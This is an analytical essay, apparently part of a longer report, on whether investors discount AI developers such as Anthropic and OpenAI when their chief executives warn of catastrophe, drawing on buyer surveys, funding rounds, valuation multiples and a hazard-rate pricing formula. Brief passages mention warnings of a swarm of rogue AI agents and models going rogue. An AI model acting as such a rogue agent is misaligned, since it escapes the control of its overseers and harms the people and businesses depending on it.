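Her argument is mainly about how Claude behaves. A bank that wants a chatbot to keep account details private doesn't particularly need the developer's chief executive to estimate the odds of human extinction. Kahn reported that many of Anthropic's precautions against catastrophe also make its models more reliable and controllable, but the models would be just as reliable if Amodei never mentioned catastrophe in public. His warnings can add to sales only by convincing buyers that the precautions are serious. Even then, the extra sales would not count toward the optimism premium, which holds the business constant.

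Businesses can want Claude whether or not their software supplier's chief executive likes Amodei's warnings. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Nick Johnston, head of strategic technology partnerships at the business software company Salesforce, as saying that customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed Salesforce toward Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Yet Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, had clashed with Amodei over his warnings about job losses.

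Safety can also reduce sales. Daniela Amodei told the Stanford audience that safety and revenue had been completely aligned "until pretty recently", but that models were now improving faster than Anthropic could understand the risks. The company had withheld its Mythos-class model from general release because of the danger of cyberattacks, and she admitted that telling customers who wanted access was uncomfortable.

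### What corporate buyers say

When the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed businesses in 2024 about why they switch language models, 46% cited security and safety, slightly more than cited price (44%) or performance (42%) (quoted in Willison, 2024). This is probably the best number available to support the argument that a reputation for safety helps AI companies raise money.

Security apparently then became a less common reason to switch. In Menlo's mid-2025 survey, 61% cited performance, 36% price and only 22% security and compliance, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. Anthropic's share of the business market still rose from 24% to 32% between the two surveys. BigDATAwire quoted Tim Tully, a partner at Menlo, as saying that teams were prioritizing "real performance in production".

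The comparison is rough because the answer options changed from "safety" to "compliance". TechBriefly (2025) reported that the 2025 survey covered 150 technical decision-makers. Only 11% of them, about 17 people, had changed providers in the previous year. Menlo also owns a stake in Anthropic. More fundamentally, corporate buyers who cite security are probably thinking about leaked data and hackers, so even the 46% figure doesn't show that buyers reward warnings about human extinction.

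Marc Andreessen's firm, a16z, is unsympathetic to such warnings, and its survey of chief information officers at large companies also emphasizes what the models can do. The survey found that coding accounted for a large part of Anthropic's gain in companies' AI spending, though OpenAI remained the most widely used provider, at 78% of companies. TechRadar reported that the intended use mattered most when companies chose a model. Kahn's interviews in 2025 also suggested that companies chose models for their capabilities. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for one product because it wrote code well, and Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, adopted Claude for some spreadsheet and presentation work because it did that work better.

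Adoption figures can't show why businesses chose Anthropic either. Mishra, in *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in an index compiled by the payments company Ramp, with 34.4% of businesses against 32.3%. Claude's coding, its guardrails or Amodei's reputation might have attracted those businesses. It would be more useful to ask buyers whether they knew what each chief executive had said about catastrophe, and whether it had affected their decision.

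### Staff, investors and the public

In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argued that Amodei's warnings had persuaded engineers, safety researchers, business buyers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence. She gave no figures for any of these groups. She also thought they would probably have trusted Anthropic anyway, in which case the warnings gained the company little.

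She thought the warnings had backfired with everyone else. Airlines learned decades ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it reminds passengers of crashes. Anthropic ran a television commercial that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether AI could be trusted, and Altman said he had taken it for satire. Polls show widespread distrust of AI, but not that Amodei caused it. He blames the industry for not yet delivering the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases. Since Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, public hostility would hurt its shareholders mainly by leading to stricter laws.

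Warnings plausibly help with hiring, but the evidence is largely what Anthropic says about itself. Daniela Amodei told Sixth Street that researchers came to Anthropic to work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and that some job candidates pressed competitors to set up similar teams. Kahn reported that the company's mission had made it easier to keep staff when Meta was reportedly offering experienced researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But employees who own shares in such a fast-growing company also have a good financial reason to stay. Evidence that researchers regularly turned down higher offers to join Anthropic would be more convincing.

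The investors who led the February round gave their reasons in Anthropic's announcement. Philippe Laffont of Coatue praised the company's focus on coding and its ability to grow quickly. Choo Yong Cheen of GIC said it had set a new standard for "safety, performance, and scale". Neither said the technology's danger had attracted him. These quotes are promotional, though, and the investors might have said something different in private.

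### Coxon's resignation

The researcher whose resignation Palihapitiya and Sacks discussed that September, Jacob Coxon, had joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts in which he warned readers not to underestimate the technology. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Some skeptics suspected a publicity stunt because Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus.

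Coxon's finances make that unlikely. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before he would have received any of its shares. He still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI, which would gain if warnings about AI raised the value of the industry. But he had accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, so he was probably not trying to promote either.

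State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) added that no bank preparing to sell shares in a company worth up to $2 trillion would want the company's head of alignment science to say, weeks before the sale, that it had no plan. Companies preparing an IPO tightly control their public statements, and Anthropic had issued no official response. The article quoted no bankers, but its reasoning is sensible. A planned warning would probably have been vaguer and come from a spokesperson.

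Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his own call for the industry to slow down, though the bankers may have wanted him to stay quiet. He may have judged that investors wouldn't mind, or thought the warning was worth a lower price.

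## The case that investors price the business and disregard the message

Amodei had some grounds for thinking that investors wouldn't mind his call for a slowdown. Two days before it, Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) quoted Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, who answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse and said the subject didn't really come up in his meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on how much revenue the companies could earn. Paul Kedrosky, an investor himself, was less sure and described investors as "all over the map".

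If Sarma is right, the optimism premium is close to zero, and growth, margins and computing costs set the price. In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*, Damodaran (2026) sorted the company's 416-page prospectus under four headings: revenue growth, profitability, reinvestment in computing, and operating and regulatory risk. Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, teaches that something can change a company's value only if it changes the company's cash flows or risk. By that rule, Amodei's 25% figure matters to shareholders only if they can learn something from it about the money Anthropic will make.

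Other investors use similar lists. In *Anthropic grew from $1B to $30B in 15 months*, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz explained why Anthropic was cheaper than comparable listed companies, citing computing costs, uncertain profits, volatile growth and political risk. He included possible safety requirements in the political risk, but not the catastrophe those requirements would be meant to prevent.

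### How PitchBook scored Anthropic

Rolfes (2026) scored Anthropic on five dimensions and gave it 8.2 out of 10 overall. The June note, *Anthropic*, was written for PitchBook, a Morningstar company that sells data on private markets.

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures | Anthropic's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | Whether customers stay and spend more, and how much revenue comes from businesses | 9.2 |
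| Moat durability | 20% | How well the company can keep rivals from taking its customers | 9.0 |
| Governance optionality | 20% | How easily it can list, merge or raise money | 8.0 |
| Capital efficiency | 20% | Run-rate revenue per dollar of capital raised | 6.5 |
| Compute independence | 15% | How much control it has over its supply of computing | 8.0 |

Catastrophe risk isn't one of the five. Rolfes also listed three "tail risks" that he thought the market had overlooked: a market correction, a geopolitical shock and a bad SpaceX IPO. When Morningstar later asked him about AI models going rogue, he treated it as an operational problem more than a science-fiction one. He advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards would delay products or limit what Anthropic could earn from its best models.

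A company's stance on safety can still affect its score through its effect on the business. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, marked Anthropic down in March after the Pentagon dispute led to a ban on federal use of its technology. He said the ban had reduced Anthropic's strategic flexibility but the company's governance hadn't deteriorated. The penalty was small, widening Anthropic's gap behind the leader, the data company Databricks, from 1.1 points to 1.3.

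In June, Rolfes also said he would view the shares less favorably if founders held concentrated voting control, as Anthropic's prospectus later showed they did. He would have counted this against the company even if Amodei had never mentioned extinction.

The scores reflect what Rolfes thinks investors should pay for. In March he found that, among the five companies he covered, those with higher scores generally had lower valuations, and he concluded that the market was pricing "narrative and optionality". This makes it harder to use his method to argue that investors price only the business, because a chief executive's warnings are part of a company's narrative. But five companies are too few to show which part of a narrative investors were paying for.

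### What $965 billion required

Rolfes also worked out what business Anthropic would need in 2030 to justify its latest private valuation of $965 billion. He assumed that investors wanted a return of 12% a year, which means the valuation would have to grow to about $1.5 trillion in four years.

He also assumed that cash flow would grow by 3% a year after 2030. A buyer who wants a 12% annual return from such a company can pay about 11 times its yearly cash flow, because 12% minus 3% is 9%, and 1 divided by 0.09 is 11.1. Anthropic would therefore need free cash flow, the money left after costs, taxes and investment, of roughly $137 billion. Rolfes's own range was slightly lower, at $120–135 billion.

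Rolfes expected a mature Anthropic to keep 30–35 cents of each dollar of revenue as free cash flow, so it would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the time. He noted that no software company of that size had grown so fast for so long.

The result depended heavily on gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Justifying the $965 billion price required a margin of 40–50%. In his pessimistic case, with a margin below 35% and slower growth, Anthropic was worth $180–290 billion. With a margin of 55% or more and faster growth, it was worth $1.15–1.65 trillion.

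Rolfes had estimated that Anthropic spent 56 cents on computing per dollar of revenue in the second quarter. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports a better result from the prospectus, with each dollar spent on computing and infrastructure bringing in $2.08. That works out at 48 cents per dollar of revenue, even with the cost of training new models included.

The third quarter was worse. Revenue rose by 47% but computing costs rose by 77%, according to Shao's (2026) *Anthropic's third quarter results mean IPO math and history are not on its side*. That implies computing costs of about 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Tunguz told Shao that the implied gross margin was still 85%, but that figure excludes training, so it isn't comparable with Rolfes's estimates.

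Investors were reportedly pressing Anthropic at the time to accept a valuation near $1.5 trillion, the bottom of the range it wanted. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told Shao that even $1.41 trillion was 40 times the past year's revenue, a multiple that only 14 of 4,110 IPOs between 1980 and 2024 had exceeded. The IPO eventually valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. This fits the view that investors haggle over growth and costs, although some might privately have wanted a discount for other reasons.

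### Adding extinction to the price

An investor can take extinction seriously and still pay the same price as one who doesn't. The reasoning starts from a standard formula for a company whose cash flow grows at a steady rate forever, with one term added for catastrophe:

value = cash flow / (r − g + h)

Here r is the return that investors require, g is the growth rate of the cash flow, and h is the hazard rate, the yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends the payments for good. If r is five percentage points higher than g and there is no hazard, the company is worth 20 times its yearly cash flow (1 divided by 0.05). A hazard rate of 1% raises the denominator to 0.06 and cuts the value to 16.7 times cash flow, a loss of one-sixth.

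One percent a year is close to the estimate of Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, who put the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10% within the next decade, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. He was worried about future systems and considered the risk from current ones low, so a constant hazard is a simplification. If the 1% hazard lasted for ten years and then disappeared, the company would be worth about 18.5 times its cash flow.

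Faster growth can offset the hazard in a company's valuation. With no hazard, one extra percentage point of growth raises the value from 20 times cash flow to 25. Adding the 1% hazard brings it back to 20. AI could plausibly bring both, so a high price doesn't show that investors think AI is safe.

Adding a 1% hazard to Rolfes's calculation would lower his $965 billion figure by about 14%, to roughly $835 billion. His pessimistic case lowers it by 70–81%, so an analyst with limited time would sensibly examine the margins first.

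### Disasters that spare other companies

These figures treat the company as if investors could put their money somewhere safer. Whether they can depends on what else the disaster destroys.

Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would bankrupt it but leave the rest of the economy intact. At the old price of 20 times cash flow, its shares now offer a lower average return than other shares, so investors sell them and buy others until the price falls to about 16.7 times cash flow. Diversifying reduces an investor's loss from the accident but doesn't remove the discount, because the developer's average payout is still lower. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, gave Axios a real example of a company-specific failure. The security firm CrowdStrike lost a large part of its market value after it released a faulty software update.

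Extinction would destroy the alternatives too. An investor who sells Anthropic and buys a supermarket chain, a farm or a government bond loses everything in the same event. At the old prices, all of these investments offer the same returns as before if humanity survives and nothing if it doesn't, so swapping one for another gains nothing. **A shared hazard lowers the fair value of every investment but gives no reason to sell one share in favor of another.**

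The only way for investors to act on a fear of catastrophe is to invest less and spend more now. If many did, share prices would fall, most of all for companies whose profits lie far in the future. With a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, a share worth 50 times cash flow would drop to 33 times, while one worth 10 times would drop to 9.1. AI developers' shares would fall more than supermarkets', but a developer whose chief executive played down the risk would fall as much as a similar one whose chief executive warned of it. Fund managers can rarely invest less, since their clients pay them to keep the money invested.

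Investors had a similar argument about nuclear war after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Peter Berezin of BCA Research put the chance of a civilization-ending nuclear war within a year at 10% and still recommended shares, because nothing else would hold its value either. The economist Willem Buiter objected in Oman Observer's *Pricing existential risk* (2022) that a chance of no future profits must lower what a share is worth today, and that markets might be in an "apocalypse-denial bubble". Buiter is right about the fair level of prices. But the optimism premium is a difference between two versions of the same company, so only Berezin's point bears on it, and he is right that extinction gives no reason to choose one asset over another. Mild reactions also have a precedent. Buiter noted in *Markets are in denial about nuclear risk* (2022) that US shares fell only about 7% during the Cuban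 Missile Crisis and recovered most of the loss when it ended.

Economists have found the same contrast for disasters that people survive, such as wars and depressions. In *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets* (2006), Barro calculated that a greater chance of disaster in one country lowers that country's share prices if its investors can buy foreign shares. A greater chance of a worldwide disaster can raise prices, because worried people save more and have nowhere safe to put the money. In his main example, a 1.7% yearly chance of worldwide disaster raised share prices from about 10 times earnings to 20. People would not have this reason to save if they expected the disaster to kill everyone.

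The risk of extinction might not affect all shares equally, however. AI developers would earn the most if AI became very powerful, which is also when it might kill everyone. Suppose powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 20% chance of causing extinction. A developer worth $4 trillion with powerful AI and $400 billion without it would lose 18% of its expected value to the risk of extinction, while a company worth the same in either case would lose 10%.

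*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents largely wrote from Chen's outline, reaches a related result in a formal model. Investors in the model pay a premium for AI shares as insurance against losing their wages to AI, and the premium shrinks as the chance of extinction rises. A higher chance of extinction could be a reason to prefer supermarket shares to AI shares, but again not to prefer Meta to Anthropic because Zuckerberg sounds calmer about the risk.

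Unlike extinction, the swarm of rogue agents that Amodei warned of in September is a disaster most companies would survive, but it could ruin the company that built the agents. Investors who disregard his estimate of the odds of extinction should still consider this warning, especially if he knows something about his own models that they don't.

### Limited liability

The law also protects shareholders from paying for much of the harm their company might do. If a company owes more than it owns, its shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but the victims generally can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings.

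Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could release a product that would add $200 billion to its value but carry a 5% chance of an accident that bankrupts it and does $10 trillion of damage to other people. Shareholders would have a 95% chance of owning a company worth $1.2 trillion, for an expected value of $1.14 trillion, so the release would gain them $140 billion. The expected damage to everyone else would be $500 billion. Even if the victims could seize everything the company was worth just before the accident, that would cover only $60 billion of the expected damage.

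So the share price can rise on a decision that leaves society much worse off, and a warning about an enormous accident should move the price little more than a warning about one just large enough to bankrupt the company.

### Warnings that change the business

The argument is weakest in assuming that a warning does not affect g. If Amodei's warnings led officials to restrict Anthropic and its growth fell by one percentage point, the value in the example would fall from 20 times cash flow to 16.7, the same loss as from a 1% chance of extinction every year. Shareholders could avoid the loss from restrictions by moving their money to unrestricted companies, so they have a much better reason to price that risk than the risk of extinction. Kedrosky told Axios that some investors feared a different intervention, in which talk of doom prompts the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute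 their holdings.

Singh thought the danger could help the business instead, because companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He and Kedrosky disagree about whether the danger would help or hurt the business, but both think investors care about how talk of danger affects the company's income or ownership.

Defenders of the view can make a narrower claim, that investors ignore a warning except for what they learn from it about the business. This is more plausible but harder to test, because defenders could attribute almost any fall in a share price to fear of regulation. The clearest evidence against it would be a lasting fall in one developer's shares, relative to its competitors', after its leader repeated odds of extinction that investors already knew and nothing else had changed.

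### Investors' own lives

Investors also have a personal interest in avoiding extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs faster growth against the chance of extinction and concludes that society spends far too little on AI safety, even under fairly conservative assumptions. But that calculation is about human welfare, which an individual investor can do little to improve by selling shares.

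Suppose a woman owns $20,000 of Anthropic shares and would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Faster AI development would raise the value of her shares by $4,000 and her risk of dying by one in a thousand. She would be $6,000 worse off, so she should want development to slow down. But if she sells, someone else buys the shares, development continues, and she gives up the $4,000 while facing the same danger. Her best course is to keep the shares and vote for politicians who would regulate the company.

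Professional managers have even less reason to sell. The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?* uses the term "existential agency risk" for the problem that money managers can't be relied on to price bets tied to their own survival. A manager who avoided AI shares for fear of extinction would get no credit from clients if it happened, because they would be dead, and might have to explain poor returns if it didn't.

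A fund that could supply a third of a $30 billion round has more influence than the woman with $20,000, because its refusal might slow the developer down. But the fund would bear the whole cost of refusing, and everyone would share the benefit, including the investors who took its place.

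## What private funding rounds show

Anthropic has found plenty of funds willing to buy its shares. Its first announced round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, and its round in May 2026 raised $65 billion. Amodei's public estimates of catastrophe risk increased over much of the same period.

| Announced | Raised | Lead investors | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
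| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn | not announced | none | none |
| 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried | not announced | none | none |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital | not announced | not announced | unknown |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed | $61.5 billion | about $1 billion | about 60 |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ | $183 billion | over $5 billion | about 37 |
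| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC, Coatue | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |

The table leaves out a round that Menlo Ventures led in early 2024. The March 2025 revenue is the figure Anthropic (2025) gave for the start of that year, so the true multiple was probably somewhat below 60.

### The first investors

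Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who led Anthropic's first funding round, invested in AI companies because he thought the technology was a threat and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He was ambivalent about Anthropic even then, because another laboratory would add to the competition, and by 2023 he considered his strategy a failure. Anthropic (2021) named the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other backers and said the money would pay for research into making AI systems more reliable. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next round, which Anthropic also presented as funding for safety research.

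Those two rounds came to $704 million, about 0.6% of the $126.8 billion that Rolfes counted as raised by June 2026. That share understates the rounds' importance, because a company that can't pay for its first models never reaches its later rounds. But ordinary venture capitalists might well have provided the money instead. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong headed *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a commenter who is apparently Tallinn wrote that "prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds", and thought that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start.

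*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues that investors paid a premium for Anthropic's safety mission between 2021 and 2023, when no other frontier laboratory offered such a mission, and that the premium should now shrink. The paper does not estimate the premium's size. Anthropic announced no valuations for its funding rounds in those years and had little or no revenue, so it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the premium.

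### What later investors said they were buying

From 2023, most of the money came from professional investors, who talked about safety differently from earlier funders. For example, Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital praised Anthropic's mission "to build reliable and honest AI systems" in a statement Anthropic published.

Mhatre, Chahal and Duesterhoeft (2025) gave a fuller explanation in *Lightspeed Announces Lead Investment in Anthropic’s $3.5B Series E Financing*. They expected the most capable models to capture most of AI's value, and thought the first company to sell reliable AI agents could redefine whole industries. They also argued that businesses won't build AI into their work unless it is reliable, interpretable and secure. Like Daniela Amodei, they treated safety as a quality of the product. Salesforce Ventures' *Anthropic’s $13B Series F* (2025) similarly credited Anthropic with seeing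 early that AI would reach mass adoption only if it was safe.

The investment firm ICONIQ helped to lead three Anthropic rounds in a row and gave its reasons each time. In September 2025 its partner Divesh Makan cited "our belief in their values". In February 2026 ICONIQ alluded to Amodei's January essay in *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic*, agreeing that how people navigate "AI's adolescence" will define its long-term impact. No other lead investor came as close to publicly endorsing a warning, though ICONIQ also wrote a good deal about Claude Code's sales. Its May post, *Tripling Down on Anthropic*, was mostly about revenue, products and the team, and referred only briefly to the "responsibility" that comes with such opportunities. The May post is also rather poor evidence of what ICONIQ thought, because Anthropic's own product drafted it. The credit reads "Written by Claude, edited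 by humans".

GIC (2026) listed "a focus on safety" among the reasons for Anthropic's market lead, along with its links to cloud providers. Three months later, none of the four firms leading the next round mentioned safety in the quotes that Anthropic (2026) published. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter cited adoption by demanding customers. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks came closest when he praised the company's mission and staff who believe their work is the most important they will ever do.

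These quotes are promotional too, but what Anthropic could show investors easily explains the change over five years. In 2021 it had little except its founders' research and intentions, and in 2026 it had $47 billion of run-rate revenue.

### How much of the rise came from revenue

A company's valuation can rise because its revenue grows or because investors pay a higher multiple of that revenue. Between February and May 2026, Anthropic's valuation rose about 2.5-fold, from $380 billion to $965 billion, while its run-rate revenue rose about 3.4-fold, from $14 billion to $47 billion. Revenue growth therefore more than accounts for the higher valuation, and the multiple fell from 27 to 20.5.

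If investors had still paid 27 times revenue in May, Anthropic would have been worth about $1.28 trillion, or $310 billion more. That gap doesn't show that Amodei's January essay lowered the valuation, because the multiple had been falling before the essay, and multiples usually fall when a company grows fast. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a company with revenue of $2, or 50 times revenue, because she expects revenue of $5 next year. If revenue reaches $5 and the company is still worth $100, the multiple falls to 20 even though nobody's opinion of the company has changed.

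The multiple also depends heavily on the date. In early January, GIC and Coatue were planning to invest at a pre-money valuation of $350 billion. Rolfes put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at $9 billion at the end of December, so they were offering about 39 times revenue. By the time Anthropic (2026) announced the deal in February, revenue growth had lowered the multiple to 27. If the May investors settled on their $900 billion pre-money valuation in April, when run-rate revenue was about $30 billion, they paid about 30 times revenue, and the multiple would have fallen from 39 to 30 between the two decisions. Outsiders don't know exactly when either group settled on its price, and at this rate of growth a few weeks can change the multiple by ten points.

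### OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI's valuation started higher and rose more slowly. The company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024 and $40 billion at $300 billion in March 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Closes $122B Raise at $852B Value as AI Capex Surge Accelerates* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced another $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank and attributed the need for money to surging demand. The round closed at the end of March with $122 billion raised at a valuation of $852 billion.

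Those three companies supplied 90% of the money. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing to AI developers, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. The large cloud companies supplied only $15 billion of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May. Anthropic's valuation is therefore better evidence than OpenAI's of what purely financial investors would pay.

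Andreessen Horowitz helped lead the same OpenAI round, according to Converge Digest. Marc Andreessen has contempt for talk of extinction, but his firm still backed Altman, who had signed the extinction statement. By then, though, Altman had become much more optimistic. The firm isn't among the significant investors that Anthropic named in its last three private rounds. It may have stayed away because of Amodei's views, or because it already owned part of Anthropic's main competitor.

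Other large funds invested in both companies. D. E. Shaw Ventures and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, helped lead Anthropic's round in February and OpenAI's in March. Amodei's essay had come out in January, but they still invested in his company as well as Altman's. If investors do choose founders who share their views on catastrophe, this seems to have little influence on the largest funds' decisions.

The valuation of Elon Musk's xAI comes from a merger. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that SpaceX was valued at $800 billion in 2025 and at $1.25 trillion after merging with xAI in February 2026. Rolfes attributed $250 billion of that to xAI. Musk ran both companies, so the $250 billion figure is weak evidence of what an outside investor would have paid in cash for xAI alone.

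Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion when it had no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in 2024 to build a safe superintelligence and nothing else. Its backers may have been paying for that focus on safety or for Sutskever's record as a researcher, and the valuation alone doesn't show which.

### The multiples in June 2026

| Company | What its leader has said | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple |
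|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei: 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| OpenAI | Altman: alarmed in 2015 and 2023, mostly hopeful in 2024 and 2025 | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| xAI | Musk: 10–20% chance that AI goes bad | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Sutskever: founded the company to make superintelligence safe | $32 billion | none | undefined |

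Comparing only Anthropic and OpenAI, using Rolfes's figures, suggests that investors discount companies whose leaders warn of catastrophe. At OpenAI's revenue multiple, Anthropic would have been worth $1.2–1.6 trillion. If Amodei's pessimism explained the whole gap, it would have cost his shareholders between $260 billion and $630 billion.

The pattern disappears when xAI is included. Musk has been warning about AI longer than any of the other leaders, and his company has by far the highest multiple. Databricks, a data company to which extinction risk is barely relevant, had a multiple of 24.8, between Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

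Among the four developers, the less a company sold, the higher its multiple, so their ranking can be explained without considering what their leaders say. Anthropic's multiple was about 60 when it had $1 billion of run-rate revenue, and it fell steadily as revenue grew. This is partly arithmetic, because the multiple is valuation divided by revenue, and partly because investors in a small company are paying mostly for future growth.

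The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is still odd, because the usual business measures favor Anthropic. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1,127% higher than a year earlier, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was up 77%, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Businesses supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and Rolfes regards them as more dependable customers than the consumers who supplied an estimated 50–60% of OpenAI's. Anthropic also had 37 cents of run-rate revenue for every dollar it had raised, compared with OpenAI's 16 cents. Rolfes concluded that one of the two companies was mispriced. The gap is the best evidence in the funding record for a warning discount.

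However, the comparison between Anthropic's and OpenAI's multiples depends on uncertain revenue figures. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for Claude through cloud companies as its own revenue, including the share those companies keep. Rolfes estimated that without this share, and without sales to its shareholders Amazon and Google, Anthropic's revenue might be only $25–35 billion. Its valuation would then be 28–39 times its revenue, a multiple level with OpenAI's or above it, although he made no matching deduction for OpenAI. He also used both $25 billion and $30 billion as OpenAI's lowest revenue figure, and the second would reduce the top of OpenAI's range from 34 to 28. Neither company had published an audited profit margin by June, so investors had to guess at that too.

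The prices also date from different months. OpenAI's investors agreed to theirs in February and March, when Anthropic's multiple was 27, inside OpenAI's range.

### When Altman changed his tone

OpenAI's funding rounds are a better test than a comparison between companies, because Altman changed his message while running the same company. He published a hopeful essay in September 2024, shortly before OpenAI raised money at a $157 billion valuation. This timing is consistent with leaders softening their language before a funding round.

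In September 2026 Altman joined Amodei's call for a slowdown and put off OpenAI's IPO. By the end of the month OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026). Altman said in a television interview that OpenAI wanted to adjust to a "new level" of AI capability without the pressure of being newly public, and that he expected investors to be "patient".

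OpenAI got most of the valuation it asked for. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company lowered its target to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors resisted the higher figure. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at that valuation (24/7 Wall St., *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). The valuation excludes the new money, so investors valued the existing company 47% higher than in March, when Altman had been more reassuring.

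His warning doesn't explain very well why investors resisted the $1.4 trillion figure, because it was already public when OpenAI named that figure weeks earlier. They might have paid the full amount if he had stayed reassuring, but in those weeks they had also learned of a lower revenue figure. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion. The earlier figure of $70 billion had come from information given to investors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

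A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times revenue of $70 billion, and $1.25 trillion is 25 times revenue of $50 billion. The revenue figure fell by 29% but the valuation fell by only 11%, so investors paid a higher multiple than OpenAI had at first seemed to want. These multiples show no clear penalty for Altman's warning, unless the investors had known the lower revenue figure all along.

The test has other flaws. In the week it sought $1.4 trillion, OpenAI also said it wouldn't release its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed its internal safety standards. That decision could have lowered the price, while the company's growing sales of coding tools would have raised it. A better test would include a similar developer that raised money the same month without changing its message. Anthropic comes closest, since Amodei had been warning for years, and investors resisted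 its price too. Deutscher reported that one shareholder wanted Anthropic to list at closer to $1 trillion, instead of the $1.5 trillion it hoped for. Investors seem to have become warier of both companies that fall, regardless of whether their chief executives had changed their tone.

### What so few companies can show

Only three of the four developers have a valuation multiple. Three companies can be ranked in six orders, so even if leaders' statements had no effect on price, the multiples would rise from the company with the most alarming leader to the one with the most reassuring leader about one time in six by chance.

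Allowing for other differences makes the problem worse. A researcher might explain the multiples with a baseline, an effect of growth and an effect of the leader's message. With three unknowns and three companies, some combination will generally fit any multiples perfectly. The size and direction of the message's estimated effect could then depend on which growth figures the researcher chose. The analysis would still not account for margins, customers or the merger behind xAI's price.

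Anthropic's earlier rounds add little evidence. Amodei ran the company throughout and was giving odds of disaster by 2023, so its later history has no period when he was reassuring to compare with the rest. Altman's change of tone in 2026 is the clearest one just before a large round, but it is only one case.

The rounds rule out the more extreme claims, that warnings shut a frontier developer out of private capital or that developers need warnings to raise money. Anthropic announced $95 billion of funding in the four months after Amodei's January essay. OpenAI closed its $122 billion round at the end of March, weeks before Altman mocked Anthropic for "fear-based marketing".

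Investors could still be paying a more ordinary premium for optimism. If Amodei's warnings lowered Anthropic's May valuation by a fifth, the company would have been worth about $1.2 trillion without them. Nobody could detect that $240 billion difference from these figures, even though it would be nearly twice all the money Anthropic had ever raised.

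## What backers and acquirers do when caution costs money

Investors lose nothing by ignoring a chief executive's estimate of the odds of extinction. Caution is harder to ignore when a company attaches a condition to its sale, refuses a contract or has a board that can remove the chief executive. Such cases are rare, and in most of them the investor also had another motive, such as gaining staff or selling chips.

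### Google, Facebook and DeepMind

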